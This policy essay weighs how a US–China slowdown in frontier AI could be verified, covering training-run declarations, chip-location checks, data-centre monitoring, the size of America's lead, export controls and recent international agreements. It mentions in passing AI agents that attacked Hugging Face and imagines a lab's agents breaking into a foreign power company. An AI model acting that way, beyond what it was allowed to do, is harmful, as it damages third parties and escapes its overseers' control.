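Under a system of declarations, a lab would report each large training run before starting it, including its location, the number of chips and the amount of computing. Frontier runs are too big to hide easily. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

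Inspectors could check whether a declaration is honest by having the lab save snapshots of the model during training. They would then rerun random stretches of the training to see whether each snapshot leads to the next. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

This method can't find a run that the lab never declared. Like a compute cap, it misses gains from better methods. Reinforcement learning also looks from outside a lot like serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers to learn from.

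Declarations are already in use in the EU, which requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. Rerunning parts of the training is a much less mature method, and no government has done it for a frontier model.

Finding undeclared runs requires tracking data centres and chips. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, has monitored the largest American sites since 2025 using satellite images and building permits. These sources show roughly how much power a site can use, but not what its chips are doing.

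Software can also help to verify where chips are. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a distant server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem nearer. The method can't locate smuggled chips that stay offline, and it wouldn't cover chips that China makes itself.

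Inspectors could compare a site's capacity with its declared work to learn what its chips are doing. If a data centre can do 100 units of computing a month, and the lab declares 60 for training and 25 for customers, the lab has to account for the other 15. Devices on the cables between chips could help distinguish training from customer use, because chips that train one large model exchange data constantly, while chips that answer separate customers don't need to.

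*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheating state would have to defeat all six. But the paper warns that many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) is somewhat more optimistic and argues that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology.

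MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the strictest proposals, would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Inspectors would then have to cover universities and medium-sized companies as well as frontier labs. A slowdown of only a year or two could use a much higher limit, because AI methods would have less time to improve.

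Embedded evaluators can learn things that hardware monitors can't detect, such as how capable an unreleased model is and whether staff are using it to build the next one. METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work is an early example. Evaluators can't inspect a facility that the lab hides from them. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI were also only weeks old in early December. Embedded evaluators are still the most practical way to start among American labs, but they are probably the least practical between the United States and China, because each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Data centres are a better place for the two countries to start, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without reading anyone's code.

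### The China objection

The main political argument against a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. It combines four claims: the American lead is short, China would keep its pace if American labs slowed, a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and the United States could not rely on any agreement with China. Someone who accepts all four should reject any American slowdown longer than the lead.

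Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he had imagined a two-year lead and said American companies might spend six months of it on safety.

Current estimates put the American lead at much less than two years. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch compares release dates, but American labs often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), and David Sacks both say six to nine months.

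In September Amodei hoped that a slowdown would add a year or two before models reach critical levels. Suppose American labs would reach those levels in two years at their present pace, and Chinese labs seven months later, after 31 months. If American labs took a year longer, they would get there after 36 months, five months behind the Chinese labs. If they instead cut their average pace by a little under a quarter, both would get there at the same time.

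The table repeats this calculation for other delays and leads. The last column uses ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs could not learn from American ones.

| Delay by US labs | China 7 months behind today | China 9 months behind today | China 13 months behind without American help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | US ahead by 5½ months | US ahead by 7½ months | US ahead by 11½ months |
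| Six months | US ahead by 1 month | US ahead by 3 months | US ahead by 7 months |
| One year | China ahead by 5 months | China ahead by 3 months | US ahead by 1 month |
| Two years | China ahead by 17 months | China ahead by 15 months | China ahead by 11 months |

On any of these estimates, the US would keep its lead after a joint six-week delay, like the one Anthropic imposed on itself in November. A two-year slowdown by the US alone would erase the lead on all of them, and a one-year slowdown would erase it unless China lost nearly all the help it gets from American labs. Amodei therefore can't get the time he wants from American companies alone, unless the lead grows or he is willing to lose it.

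### Would China keep its pace?

The weakest of the four claims is probably that Chinese labs would carry on at the same speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that today's gap between American and Chinese models matters less than the gap there would be if American labs slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, training tasks bought from the suppliers American labs use, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

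The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. The scale of distillation makes this plausible, if the labs' reports are right. ChinaTalk notes that in September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign that involved 151 million exchanges with Claude.

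The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to copy and less research to steal. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion and says that limits on computing or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

These arguments suggest a slowdown would be less risky, but a long one would still carry some risk. Chinese labs already have access to the current American models and could keep learning from them for some time after a slowdown began. The 13-month column in the table is therefore close to a best case for the US.

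ChinaTalk also argues that American labs could give up a lot of computing power without losing much ground, since each step in capability needs several times more of it. IFP's figures allow a rough check. If 16 times the computing gives a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. Halving the computing that American labs use to develop new capabilities would therefore set them back about three months, or roughly half the present lead, and would give them only about three months for safety work. To gain a full year this way, the labs would have to cut that computing to about a thirteenth of its current level.

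In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts less weight on months. He estimates that the US has nine times China's AI computing power, and expects this to matter more as AI takes over research, because more chips will then mean more researchers. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American labs each had a fifth of the US total, each would have less than twice as much as a pooled Chinese project. A joint slowdown might reduce this problem if the labs shared safety research, but merging their capability research would defeat the purpose of the slowdown.

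### How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

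A lead of a few weeks might matter little in general ability, but it could matter more in hacking, because an attacker needs to find a weakness only once. And if recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull away quickly, even a short lead could become permanent. This is a harsher version of the two-lab example, with countries in place of companies. So the people who most fear runaway AI have reason both to slow down and to fear losing the lead.

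It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US must be before it can slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, the objection would still apply after the lead had doubled. Anyone who raises it should be willing to say how many months of lead would change their mind.

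### Export controls first, then an agreement

Amodei wants the US and its allies to widen their lead over China and then negotiate. He wants them to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, to prevent smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres, and to protect labs against theft and distillation. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks this could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

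That may be too late for the slowdown he has in mind. If controls added four months to a seven-month lead every year, the lead would take a little over four years to reach two years, but Amodei worries about what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months. Measures against distillation could work faster. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

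Chips are the stronger part of his case. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. Tighter controls are difficult, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, because Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and Chinese companies can rent American chips in South-East Asia.

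Amodei describes a range of agreements that could be negotiated. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A limit on the overall pace of development would be hardest, because a country could gain so much by cheating. Any agreement would have to be strongly verifiable, or narrow enough that cheating would not give a country a decisive military advantage.

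A narrow agreement is a sensible way to start. If a country would gain little by cheating, the two sides are in the milder version of the two-lab example, where verification may be enough. For example, either country would give up little under a ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons, and the ban could hold even if each had some doubt that the other was complying.

### What Beijing and Chinese companies have said

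The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports. The complaint is partly accurate, since Amodei openly wants to hold China back while asking it to cooperate. Beijing could reasonably doubt that a country trying to widen its lead would honour a joint limit. But if China expected to catch up soon, it would have little reason to accept one. Export controls may make China more interested in a deal, but they also make it trust the US less.

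China prefers a forum it helps to run. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises developing countries' access to AI as well as safety.

Chinese companies have accepted some safety commitments too. Zhipu, a Beijing lab, was one of 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed similar promises through an industry alliance. Those promises cover testing and risk management but not the pace of development. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A company in that position might accept limits on its development in return for better access to chips, but Amodei's plan doesn't offer that exchange.

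### The dialogue agreed in September

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep talking about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the US side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Diplomats had held a first round of AI talks under President Biden in 2024.

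An incident channel would be useful even without a slowdown. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. With a channel, the American side could quickly explain what had happened and help engineers stop the agents. But neither side would learn from the channel how fast the other was developing AI, and an alarmed government might not believe the explanation.

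Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The two sides had planned to hold their next exchange by the end of November, but by early December neither government had announced any limit on AI development or a way to verify one. They could still use such talks to prepare for a limit, for instance by agreeing on what counts as a large training run.

### The Paris call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together, partly by video, to continue talks from the G7 summit in June. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). So did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft,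 Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also joined.

Developers promised to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their advanced models, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build ways to shut them down. The signatories will develop a common evaluation framework that covers hacking, nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They will publish results that aren't sensitive in a public database, in a standard format. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that they agreed to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

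Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. The channels could matter most for a future slowdown, because an employee may be the only person who can reveal a secret training run. But they would do little in the hardest case, where an engineer in a Chinese or American lab would have to report the run to a foreign government at great risk.

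None of the reported commitments limits the pace of development. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties. Much of the text overlaps with SAFA's planned work, but the signatories are more varied than SAFA's members. They include Cohere, whose chief executive had accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel, and two of those labs. Hugging Face also signed, as did the company whose agents had attacked it.

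BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The US Treasury secretary attended, and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part, but neither Britain nor Japan is on A Haber's list of signatories. Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Google's absence from the signatories is odd because it is helping to plan SAFA and Hassabis had called for international standards.

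The call remains open to new signatories. It can't bring about a slowdown without the two countries that have nearly all the frontier labs, but it could make one easier later if the common evaluations give governments a shared way to describe how capable a model is.

### Burnham's proposed pact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a global pact on AI, which Hassabis has endorsed. It was still a proposal in December. Burnham joined the Paris meeting remotely and offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. That would help with evaluation, but Britain has no power over American or Chinese training runs.

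Burnham's best opportunity will come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, the two governments that stayed out of the Paris call. He plans to put AI high on the agenda, but persuading them will be hard. The US urged other governments to take a hands-off approach to AI at a G20 technology meeting in September 2026, Insurance Journal reported. The G20 also works by consensus, so either country could keep any limit on development out of the group's conclusions.
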